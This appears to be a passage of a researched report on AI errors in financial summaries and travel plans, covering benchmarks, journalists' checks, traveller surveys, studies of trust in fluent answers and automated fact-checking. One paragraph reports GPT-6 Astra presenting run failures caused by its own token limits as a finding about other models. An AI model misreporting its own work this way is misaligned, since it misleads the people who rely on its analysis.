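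Financial tools that gave better access to documents helped some models but not all. GPT-5.5 met 20.7% of the criteria with its built-in web search and 43.5% with the financial tools. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 33.0% to 45.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at about 30%. The tools did more than improve the search, so fetching the right document may not explain the whole gain.

The study also shows that memory can cause problems before a model has read anything. More than a quarter of the web pages that Claude Fable 5 tried to open were on sites that had not come up in its searches, so it had supplied the addresses from memory. These attempts failed more often than those based on search results, partly because some of the addresses did not exist. Relying on remembered addresses can leave a model without the document it needs, which is a different problem from using a remembered figure instead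 of the one on the page.

A summary also has to select the figures that matter, which takes judgement. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own everyday work, such as planning research and analysing data, and graded the results as it would an employee's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that called for judgement.

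In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them. Newer models did not solve the problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, and that they struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks.

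A financial summary could contain a similar mistake, though Epoch's tasks were not financial summaries. For example, it could copy Gap's reported operating income correctly and still mislead an investor by presenting it as a sign that the shops were doing well, when much of it came from the one-off sale of the distribution centre.

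## Travel plans made with search and maps

Afar's *If You're Using AI to Plan Your Travel* describes a campervan trip that Catherine Jackson Moynihan asked ChatGPT to plan from North Carolina to northern Minnesota, with less than six hours of driving a day. Part of the route went straight across Lake Michigan. She later gave the same task to Google's Gemini, which can use Google Maps. Its route went around the lake but included a day with too much driving.

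A model can use map data to rule out a road across a lake. But Moynihan's limit on driving was in the request rather than the map data, so the model had to check each day of the route against it. Having the right map did not ensure that the model would do this.

### What live data fix and what they leave open

Search helps a lot with single facts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports how two systems that could browse the web did on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. ChatGPT agent got 7.9% wrong, and the older o3 got 4.6% wrong, fewer than it did without browsing. Some of the errors counted against ChatGPT agent may have been flaws in the answer key.

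A travel plan also depends on details that change and on how the stops fit together. The table shows what live sources can contribute.

| Part of the plan | What a live source can supply | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a place exists, and where | A map listing with an address | The place has closed, or the model relies on a web page that invented it |
| Price | Today's price from a booking system | The price rises or the tickets sell out before the traveller books |
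| Opening hours | The usual weekly hours | The listing lacks winter hours or a closure after a storm |
| Travel time | The driving or walking time between two points | Parking, queues and shuttle buses take longer than planned |
| Order of the days | Times and distances to plan with | Every stop is real, but nobody could visit them all in a day |
| Choice of sights | Ratings and reviews | A main sight is missing |

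Old pages about a place can outnumber new ones. Afar gives the example of Golden Poppy, a Paris restaurant that ChatGPT still described as open after it closed in June 2024. Many people had written about its opening in 2023, but few wrote about the restaurant that replaced it. A search can also return a false page that is recent and on a real tour operator's site, like the one about the Weldborough hot springs.

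A web search is a poor substitute for a map when checking distances. A writer for Afar asked the chatbot Perplexity about walking from Prince's former home near Minneapolis to a restaurant. The answer described the walk as "short", but Google Maps showed a 38-minute route along a busy highway.

An itinerary can allow too little time even when its driving time is accurate. Ullman (2026), in *Using AI to plan your trip?*, imagines an itinerary in which a traveller leaves the town of St. George at 8 a.m. and starts a hike in Utah's Zion National Park at 9. If the drive to the visitor centre takes the full hour, the traveller has no time to park or ride the shuttle bus to the trail. Visitors have to take the shuttle in season because the road is closed to private cars.

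### TravelPlanner's two rules

Travel plans are hard to grade against the real world because opening hours and prices change between tests. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a closed database instead, so that every model has the same fixed facts. The database holds nearly four million records, most of them flights, and an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) can search it for flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and places to stay.

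The test has 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. Each has a budget, and some add requirements such as a room that allows pets. Two of the rules measure the faults that matter most here:

- Everything in the plan must come from the database. Anything else counts as a hallucination.
- The plan must not leave out key information, such as where the traveller will sleep.

Other rules include not repeating restaurants, taking sensible routes and meeting minimum stays. For every request, graduate students wrote a plan that met all the rules, taking about 12 minutes on average.

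GPT-4-Turbo, the version of GPT-4 in the test, met all the rules in 0.6% of 1,000 plans. No other model that had to find its own information produced a plan that did. The researchers also gave GPT-4-Turbo an easier version of the test, with the necessary information provided at the start. The ranges below cover three levels of difficulty.

| Rule | Plans that passed when the model searched | Plans that passed when it received the information |
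|---|---|---|
| Everything comes from the database | 31–37% | 72–79% |
| No key information is missing | 53–58% | 95–96% |
| The trip is within budget | 4–10% | 25–37% |
| All rules | 0.6% | 4.4% |

Many of the invented and missing details resulted from incomplete searching. A seven-day trip needed four flight searches, but GPT-4-Turbo recorded the results of only 0.8 on average. It then either made up the missing details or left them out. When the model was given the information, omissions almost disappeared, but more than a fifth of the plans still contained something that was not in the database. In one, the model gave the same flight number for the outward and return journeys, misplacing a real fact rather than inventing one.

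A real restaurant that the model learned about in training would count as a hallucination if the database didn't list it. The rule on missing information covers only basic parts of the trip, so a plan could pass it without mentioning a permit that the traveller needed.

### From 0.6% to about half

Later tests use better models but also different rules, so their scores do not form a single trend. *TripTailor* (2025) reports that GPT-4o produced plans that were both feasible and sensible only 21.5% of the time, even with complete information on the places in a reference plan.

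*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used real data on Chinese cities and added obstacles that a model could discover only by searching, such as a sight closed on the planned day. The best model, GPT-5.2, averaged 85.8 out of 100, but only 35.0% of its plans were correct in every respect.

The two figures are consistent. The average combines eight checks of whether a plan is workable, which GPT-5.2 passed 88.5% of the time, with one check of the traveller's own requirements, which it passed 83.3% of the time. If the checks were independent, the share of plans passing all nine would be

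0.885^8 × 0.833 = 31%

A plan can therefore be mostly right and still fail, as a traveller would find on reaching the closed sight.

One remedy is to hand the scheduling to a solver, a conventional program that searches for a combination of options meeting every rule. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) reports that solvers and specially trained planners "largely close the feasibility gap" on tests in the TravelPlanner line. A solver can guarantee that a visit falls within the listed opening hours, but it can't check whether those hours are out of date.

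### Invented items, missing items and broken constraints

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TREK*, give the clearest breakdown of what goes wrong. They built a fictional but consistent database of 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in 375 cities. A program checks every plan, and each of the 533 solvable requests has a reference plan with a perfect score.

GPT-5.6 did best of 15 models, producing a perfect plan for 46.2% of the solvable requests. The median was 6.6%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a perfect plan 4.9% of the time. The table shows how often each fault occurred in the tasks to which it applied, for GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

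| Type | Fault | GPT-5.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented item | At least one flight, hotel, attraction or car is not in the database | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Missing item | A required element is missing, such as a named hotel or a night's lodging | 12.8% | 15.0% |
| Missing item | A city is missing from a trip to several | 9.6% | 6.7% |
| Broken constraint | There is too little time to get from one stop to the next | 13.3% | 85.4% |
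| Broken constraint | A visit does not fit the opening hours or is too short | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| Broken constraint | The trip is over budget | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Unstated need | A booking does not suit the type of traveller | 53.7% | 77.3% |

The two models invented items about equally often, but DeepSeek-V3.2 was over six times as likely to leave too little time between stops. Both had a free tool that gave the exact minimum travel time the program would require. A plan can therefore include only real places and be impossible to follow, even when the model can look up the travel times.

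Looking up places worked especially well when the request was impossible. The test also has 267 such requests, a third of which ask for a hotel, attraction or type of car that does not exist in the database. GPT-5.6 declined 97.0% of them and gave the right reason. A model with a reliable list of places can usually catch an invented name in a user's request.

The figure for unstated needs requires more caution. A request might mention that the traveller is disabled, has pets or likes photography, and the program checks whether each booking has a facility listed for that type of traveller. Leaving out wheelchair access for someone who needs it is a serious omission, but a rooftop terrace for a photographer is closer to a matter of taste. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that surveys support the existence of these groups of travellers but not the specific lists of facilities.

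Because the database is fictional, a real place can also count as invented. Amazon's Nova-Pro scheduled a visit to Hagia Sophia on a trip to Istanbul, and the plan failed because the database did not include Hagia Sophia. A real traveller would be more likely to complain if the plan left it out. TREK requires at least one attraction in each city where the traveller sleeps, but not the most important one, so its scores do not measure how often plans miss a main sight.

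Qi and colleagues could not test Claude models from their location, and they published their results before GPT-6 came out. The strongest models of December 2026 may therefore be able to score higher than 46.2%, the best score in this study.

### Plans in a changing city

*LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents a harder test. Its 1,237 tasks take place in a simulation of six real cities, built mainly from Google's data on places and routes. The nine models tested could look up places, traffic, weather and local events. Some tasks also required the model to have found evidence for its answer, so a correct guess about a café would fail.

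Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest overall success rate, at 27.8%. On the longest tasks, such as a three-day visit to Shanghai with fixed hotel times and daily budgets, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for first with 8.7%. The average for all nine models was 3.4%. The nine did not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

Unsupported claims about places were the main cause of 37.3% of the failures when the city stayed the same. This figure is a share of failures, not of all claims or plans, and it is uncertain because language models also sorted the failures by cause. Such claims are still much more prominent than invention is in TREK, probably because LiveGeo's tasks require details such as whether a café is quiet or a neighbourhood is safe at night, while TREK mainly checks whether the items in a plan exist.

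For 149 of the tasks, the researchers made a second version in which something important changed while the model was working, such as a restaurant closing or traffic blocking a route. The average success rate fell from 19.1% to 5.7%, and to 4.0% when unrelated changes happened as well.

The models made 72% to 95% of their searches in the first third of the time available. In nearly a third of the runs where a model had looked up a detail that later changed, it never checked that detail again. But missing these changes was only part of the problem. Three of the models had an average success rate of 21.9% when nothing changed, 16.3% when they received every relevant update directly, and 7.2% when they had to discover the changes themselves.

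A travel plan is more likely to become outdated in the weeks before the trip than in the minutes a chatbot often takes to write it. A museum may change its hours between the search and the visit, and the plan will still show the old hours unless someone runs the search again.

### A baseball stadium in the sea

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It could do web research and operate a browser for the user. In the launch video, the presenters showed a plan for visiting every Major League Baseball stadium in the United States, and the map included a stop in the Gulf of Mexico.

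Landymore reports in *OpenAI’s New AI Agent Takes One Hour to Order Food* that the game times also appeared to be wrong, but he does not specify which ones, or whether the tour left out any stadiums. The presenters generally did not comment on such mistakes, though one, Yash Kumar, said, "Cool looking map, I guess".

The agent may have invented the stadium it placed in the sea, used the wrong coordinates for the right stadium, or made a mistake in drawing the map. A wrong game time would be a worse error for a fan, because it is much harder to notice on a map than a stop in the sea.

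### Itineraries checked by hand

Journalists and travel writers have also found useful routes mixed with wrong details. Food Drink Destinations' *What the Data Says About How Travelers Really Use AI in 2026* describes trying an AI-planned trip to France. The writers praised the order of the cities and the suggestion of La Rochelle, a coastal town that none of their well-travelled friends had mentioned. But the AI gave wrong restaurant hours and menus and recommended a wine tasting that did not exist.

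Storms had left some attractions in Hawaii open only on certain days, so Michelle Jensen, who runs the travel business Travel HerStory, looked up each one's schedule herself. She then had Claude fit the attractions into a two-week trip across three islands. She told Ullman that she "did recheck its homework", but that Claude had saved her time. Looking up the schedules first reduces the risk of wrong hours, although a model can still misplace a time that the user has supplied.

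Omissions also appeared in hotel information when the British consumer organisation Which? compared Tripadvisor's AI summaries with guest reviews in 2026. Several guests at the Garza Blanca resort in Cancún had reported falling ill in the previous 12 months, but the summary praised its "immaculate cleanliness". The reports were in the site's own reviews, so missing data does not explain the omission. A summary of mostly favourable reviews may accurately reflect the majority and still leave out what a family choosing a hotel would most want to know.

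Some earlier failures were cruder. Which?'s *Can a robot book your holiday?* used five AI tools to plan a holiday in Greece, and their advice included using an insurer that did not exist. In Axios' *AI isn't 100% ready for trip-planning just yet*, from November 2023, a reporter asked three planners for a road trip from New York to California, and one returned five days of sightseeing in New York City.

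These checks are good evidence that particular errors occur, but they don't show how often. Each covers one trip or a few hotels, and writers are more likely to report a striking mistake than a trip that went as planned. In Afar, the management professor Jungho Suh cites a 2024 study in which chatbots' travel plans were free of errors only 10% of the time, though he notes that the technology has improved since then.

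### What travellers report

Surveys reach far more people, but they measure what travelers report. Slashdot's *What Happens When AI Directs Tourists to Places That Don't Exist?* quotes the BBC article that described the hike up Mount Misen, which also cited a 2024 survey. Among people who had used AI to help plan their travels, 37% said it could not provide enough information, and around 33% reported false information. The 37% figure is better known, but it measures missing information rather than invented facts. Rihlat Travel News attributes the survey to Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain.

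A more detailed survey appeared in September 2026. Greetwell (2026) commissioned an online poll of 1,000 American adults who had taken an overnight leisure trip in the past year. Of these, 485 had used or tried AI for travel. They could report more than one problem:

| Problem with an AI recommendation | Share of AI users |
|---|---|
| Wrong prices, hours or other details | 27% |
| Fully booked or unavailable | 21% |
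| Wrong for what they had asked | 17% |
| A place, tour or activity that did not exist | 16% |
| A business that had closed permanently | 10% |
| At least one problem | 55% |

The 16% is the source of headlines about "1 in 6" users. It is the share of people who remembered at least one such recommendation, not the share of recommendations that were unreal. Suppose that every user had received the same number of recommendations, n, and that each was equally likely to be unreal. The error rate that would produce Greetwell's figure is

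1 − (1 − 0.16)^(1/n)

The error rate is 3.4% with five recommendations each and 0.17% with 100 each. Greetwell's published results do not include the number of recommendations, so the same answer could reflect very different error rates.

Nobody checked the reported cases either. A traveller who couldn't find a bar may have concluded that it never existed when in fact it had moved or closed. Others may have been recommended an invented place and never tried to go there. The list of problems also has no category for missing information, which many travellers would not have noticed anyway.

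KRDO's *Survey* (2026) notes that Greetwell is a travel concierge company, so it benefits if travellers doubt AI and prefer human help. Civitatis, a travel platform that surveyed more than 7,000 travellers, has the same interest. According to TravelMole's *Study* (2026), nearly half of those who had used AI to plan a trip reported incorrect or outdated information, especially about hours, prices and availability. Neither survey separates chatbots that used live search or maps from those that answered from memory, so the results don't show how much live data helped.

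## Why readers trust fluent answers

Readers often treat good writing as a sign that the facts are right, although a well-written answer can still be wrong. Such an answer gives them little reason to look for errors, and surveys of travellers count only the errors that people noticed.

### Four separate qualities

Readers tend to confuse four qualities of an answer. Fluency is how smoothly it reads, and detail is how specific it is. Expressed confidence is how sure the wording sounds, which can differ from the model's internal probabilities. Accuracy is whether the answer is true. The table shows four possible answers about a museum that closes at 6 p.m.

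| Answer | Fluent | Detailed | Confident | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The museum closes at 5:15 p.m." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Museum it close 6 p.m." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The museum closes in the evening." | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "I think the museum closes at 6 p.m., but I'm not sure." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Someone who picked the answer that was fluent, detailed and confident would pick the only wrong one.

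### What good writing used to show

When people write, clarity and precision often go with knowledge. A clear account of a company's results usually comes from someone who has read and understood them. An analyst who writes that an operating margin was 3.9% has normally looked it up or worked it out, while someone who hasn't is more likely to write "about 4%" or leave the figure out.

How much an exact answer reveals depends on how often people give one without knowing:

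odds that the source knows, after an exact answer = odds before × P(exact answer if it knows) / P(exact answer if it doesn't)

Suppose half the people in a town know when the museum closes. Of those who know, 90% give an exact time, and of those who don't, 10% do. A visitor who hears an exact time can then be 90% sure that the speaker knows, up from 50% before hearing the answer. Now suppose a chatbot has the information half the time but gives an exact time in 95% of its answers either way. After hearing an exact time, the visitor can still be only 50% sure that the chatbot has the information. Real chatbots sometimes decline to answer, so an exact time is some evidence that they have the information, but a model can produce an exact time as easily as a vague one. Bing's unsupported $0.42 for Gap's earnings per share looked just as precise as the correct sales figure.

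People treat precision as a sign of confidence. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes experiments in which participants thought someone who answered "2,611 miles" was more confident than someone who answered "2,600 miles". In a price-guessing game played for money, another 163 people preferred advisers who had made more precise guesses, such as $63 instead of $60. Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that these choices reflect how confident the advisers seemed, not how much they knew. The advisers were presented as people, so readers may infer less from a chatbot's figures.

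Readers may rely less on good writing once it becomes easy to produce, as employers did on the job site Freelancer.com. In April 2023, the site gave some of its workers a tool that wrote cover letters. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million letters from before and after the launch. The correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the worker fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, which employers could not tell apart from the others. Employers relied more on workers' past records. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site to simulate a market in which employers could learn nothing about ability from letters. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

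Something similar has happened in science. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million papers posted online before peer review. Papers with more complex language were more likely to reach a journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The researchers measured complexity by sentence and word length, which is not the same as fluency, and they had to estimate AI use from each paper's abstract.

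Employers on Freelancer.com could adjust because they received about 50 bids per job and later saw how the work turned out. A traveller usually has only one itinerary and doesn't learn whether it gives the right closing time for a museum until they get there.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities that readers could not see. The 301 participants each saw 40 answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

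In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also overestimated how often the models got the multiple-choice questions right. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at judging the answers.

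In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across all three models, participants' average chance of rating a right answer above a wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation.

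The models in these experiments answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly, partly because the researchers chose questions with a wide range of difficulty. The best chatbots of late 2026 would answer far more of them correctly, so the same level of trust would be less of a mistake. But readers would be no better at spotting the remaining wrong answers.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found a similar weakness in a much larger sample, where people rated wrong chatbot answers almost as accurate as right ones. Each of 5,151 American adults spent at least 30 seconds looking at one right or wrong answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. One of the wrong answers gave a starting dose five times too high. On a five-point scale of accuracy, the right answers averaged 3.78 and the wrong ones 3.63.

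The researchers then revealed whether the answer was correct. Among participants who had seen some indication of the chatbot's confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Participants cared about accuracy, but most couldn't judge it from the answer alone.

### Travel advice with known errors

*AI Hallucinations in Tourism* (Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez, 2026) tested how errors affect people's willingness to follow travel advice. The researchers asked 1,004 students to imagine a three-day trip to Barcelona and showed them ChatGPT's suggestions for sights, a restaurant and a route to the Sagrada Família. About half also read that the restaurant did not exist, that the route was inadvisable and that two of the sights were not close together.

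The researchers told one group of students about the errors in ChatGPT's advice. According to the paper, the other group saw the same responses without the added text. Students who were told about the errors still rated the advice 3.9 out of 7 for accuracy, compared with 4.5 in the other group. The experiment shows how people react to errors they know about, but not whether they would have noticed them on their own.

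The errors had no significant direct effect on whether students intended to follow the itinerary. The paper instead proposes a chain in which errors make the advice seem less accurate, which makes it seem less useful, which lowers trust, which lowers intention. Multiplying the strength of each link gives the size of the whole effect:

−0.150 × 0.672 × 0.241 × 0.704 = −0.017

A shorter route leads straight from the errors to lower trust and then to lower intention:

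−0.279 × 0.704 = −0.196

The shorter route is more than ten times as strong as the full chain, so the full chain explains only a small part of the effect. The order of the links is also uncertain because the students gave all the ratings in one questionnaire. Someone who liked the itinerary may have rated it highly on everything.

A second experiment, with 241 students, added a message about a friend who had followed ChatGPT's advice. Intention to follow the itinerary averaged 4.9 out of 7 when the friend's trip went well and 3.3 when it went badly. The interaction between errors and bad outcomes, meaning any extra harm from the combination beyond what the two do separately, was not significant. The paper calls it significant but gives a p-value of 0.183, well above the usual limit of 0.05.

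### Wording that expresses doubt

Readers respond when a chatbot expresses doubt. In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, answers that began with "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence, and "I am somewhat sure" had a smaller effect. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

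A confident tone is a useful guide to accuracy only if the model sounds more confident when it is more likely to be right. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which models stated an average confidence of 94%, however good or bad their explanations were. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared four measures of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities matched accuracy best, followed by agreement between repeated answers, expressions of doubt in words, and finally the percentages that models stated.

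People also read the same words differently. Terranova and colleagues asked seven to ten native speakers of each language to rate how sure a model seemed in various answers. Japanese speakers rated confident wording lower than speakers of most of the other languages did, while Italian and Hindi speakers rated very doubtful wording higher. With so few people per language, these differences need confirmation.

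Percentages are not necessarily clearer. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, some of the eight participants read a confidence score as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was right. One took high confidence to mean "okay, you double-checked, you verified", and so saw no need to check the answer.

In the same researchers' large experiment, readers gave answers with a high-confidence indicator an accuracy score of 3.77 and those with a low-confidence indicator 3.62. The researchers had assigned the indicators regardless of whether the answers were right, yet the indicators affected readers' scores about as much as whether the answers were actually right.

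Highlighting how certain a model is can lower readers' overall trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search results to a representative sample of 4,927 Americans. Some saw the model's less certain passages highlighted in orange, and others also saw highly certain passages in green. Both versions lowered trust, but orange alone lowered it more. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether it marks high or low confidence, but nobody saw green alone, so the experiment can't isolate its effect.

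### Citations that few people open

Li and Aral found that adding references raised participants' trust in the search results, and that it made no difference whether the references were valid, broken or invented. Most of the questions were about public policy, so the effect could differ for travel plans or company results.

A reader who opened an invented reference would soon discover the problem, but few people open references. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and people clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to those pages. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one. Many of these searches may have been for facts too trivial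 to check, and the study counted clicks on only the first three sources.

Even people asked to judge accuracy often skip the sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students clicked only about 12% of them. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for chatbots with poorer references. The sample is too small for firm conclusions.

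People describe themselves as more careful than counts of clicks on cited sources suggest. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they verified answers some of the time, though only 14 people said they always did. Both kinds of evidence can be right, since someone who checks one answer a month verifies "some of the time". The most common method was to look for information elsewhere online, which click counts would miss. In everyday matters, including trip planning, 59% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure, compared with 72% for financial planning.

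The Bing demonstration had a large and attentive audience, yet days passed before anyone published the errors. Gap's results were public, and journalists had a reason to check Bing's figures against them. In the same week, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value after Reuters reported a single error in a demonstration of Google's chatbot. Gordon links the delay to people's trust in well-written answers. It may also be that few people thought to check a product launch against a clothing company's accounts.

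### The cost of distrust

Readers also make mistakes by rejecting correct answers. On the multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues let participants give their own answer after seeing the model's. Participants kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. Their suspicion had some basis, because the models answered about 50% of all the questions correctly, but they didn't know enough to find a better answer.

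Distrust can also have little to do with accuracy. Li and Aral's participants trusted the same text less when they believed AI had produced it than when they saw it as ordinary search results, although this difference was less robust than the study's other findings. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance on AI but also led people to reject more correct answers.

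Suppose a travel plan contains 100 claims, of which 90 are right. The table compares three readers, using made-up numbers.

| What the reader does | Wrong claims accepted | Right claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts everything | 10 | 0 |
| Reads a general warning and rejects 30 claims at random | 7 | 27 |
| Rejects only the 17 claims that carry a specific warning | 2 | 9 |

The general warning makes the second reader more suspicious but no better at finding the errors. The third reader rejects fewer claims and avoids more mistakes, because the warnings cover eight of the ten wrong claims but only nine of the 90 right ones. The aim is therefore to match readers' trust to accuracy rather than lower it overall.

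Readers who can better tell when to doubt an answer do not always make better decisions. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants judged the model's answers more accurately when the wording matched its internal confidence. They still chose no more right answers themselves, because they had only their own knowledge to rely on. A traveller who doubts the time of the last ropeway, however, can check the timetable.

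## How invented and missing facts are detected

One ropeway time is easy to look up, but a plan may contain dozens of such details, and its wording rarely shows which ones to doubt. There are four main ways to find the errors, and each misses certain kinds.

| Method | How it works | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-by-claim checking | A person or a model compares each claim with a source | Claims that the source contradicts or doesn't support | Omissions, and errors that the source also contains |
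| Rules | A program looks up a value in a record or redoes the arithmetic | Wrong figures, impossible schedules, places with no listing | Errors in the record, and claims with no record |
| Repeated questions | Software asks a model the same thing several times and measures disagreement | Guesses that vary | Errors that the model repeats, and omissions |
| Checklist | Someone lists what the answer needs before reading it | Omissions | Items that nobody thought to list, and false claims |

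Probes, which look for signs of error in a model's internal activity, are a further option for anyone with access to that activity.

### Splitting an answer into claims

"The museum opened in 1998 and closes at 5 p.m. on Sundays" makes two claims. If only the first is true, marking the whole sentence right or wrong hides something either way. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore scored answers one claim at a time. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, and freelancers compared each claim with Wikipedia. The score of a biography is

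score = claims that the source supports / all claims

ChatGPT's biographies each contained about 35 claims, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from Perplexity, which could search the web. Those systems are long out of date, but researchers still use the method.

Accuracy fell towards the end of the biographies, so a reader who checked only the first few claims would have overestimated the accuracy of the rest. Perplexity's citations wouldn't have helped a reader choose which sentences to check, because about 36% of its supported sentences had a citation, and so did about 38% of its unsupported ones.

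Models now usually split the answers into claims, and they do it well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a hand check of 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the original answer. Another 13 made no sense on their own, just as "it closes at 5 p.m." makes no sense without the name of the museum.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting a claim into parts improved accuracy when each part had its own matching evidence. When the evidence was less specific or the verdicts on the parts were unreliable, splitting could leave accuracy unchanged or reduce it. Checking claims separately can also miss errors in how they fit together. For example, a travel plan may give the correct hours for two museums but leave no time to get from one to the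 other.

### People as checkers

Checking by hand cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography, or 10 to 15 cents per claim. Two freelancers judging the same claims agreed 88% to 96% of the time. But comparing a biography with Wikipedia is fairly easy, and people do much worse on harder material. Brereton swapped two of Gap's margins while correcting Bing, even though the source was a short public document.

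*NewsBench* (2026) asked experts to verify claims from AI-written news reports. Their agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and experts could reasonably disagree about how much evidence "most" requires. A fact-checker reviewed over 200 claims that an AI judge had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of them, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous.

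Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested specialists more directly. They hid claims with known answers in AI-written research reports on subjects the specialists had published on. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these claims correctly. Most of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so many of the specialists' mistakes were probably failures to spot one.

The specialists then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of automated checkers, and after three rounds their accuracy had reached 90.9%. In one round, they kept a correct verdict against a wrong automated one in 13.3% of cases and gave up a correct verdict in only 2.8%, so they were not simply copying the checkers. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same claims again. Still, the result suggests that it makes sense for software to gather the evidence and a person to decide whether it is good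 enough.

### Models as checkers

A model checks facts poorly when it has to rely on its memory. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge InstructGPT's claims without any source, InstructGPT scored 82%, almost twice the 42.5% it got from human checkers. When ChatGPT had passages from Wikipedia in its context, the score was 48%.

The best automated checker tested came within two percentage points of the human scores. However, a checker can estimate a model's overall accuracy well and still misjudge many of the individual claims a traveller cares about, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out in an average.

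SAFE, a checker released in 2024, splits an answer into claims and runs Google searches for each one. MiniCheck, from the same year, is a small model trained to compare claims with a document, and it matched GPT-4 at this task. LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark introduced with MiniCheck, contains claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a given text.

In November 2026, the best systems on this benchmark scored about 79.5% on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a system accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report that their system, which combines the verdicts of three models, accepted 81.9% of the supported claims and caught 77.2% of the unsupported ones. They sell the system, but they have published its verdict on each of the 29,320 claims so that others can check the score.

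The averages hide large differences between tasks. In summaries of news articles, a typical error was one wrong detail in an otherwise accurate text, similar to a wrong closing time in a good itinerary. The system caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims in these summaries, while one of its three models caught only 21 when used alone. On answers to specialists' questions, no leading system scored much above 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

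When checking a claim requires a search, accuracy depends partly on how much the checker reads. On DeepFact's research reports, SAFE and three similar checkers, which mostly judge claims from short search extracts, were right 52% to 59% of the time. They often rejected true claims because they had not found the evidence. An agent that searched repeatedly and looked for answers in whole documents was right 83% of the time, or 87% when it ran on GPT-5. The gap would probably be smaller for a travel plan, because a fact such as a museum's closing time usually appears in a single line.

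Thorough checking is also expensive. The agent cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, so a plan with 40 claims would cost about $46. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim, or about $8 for the plan, but accuracy fell to 76%.

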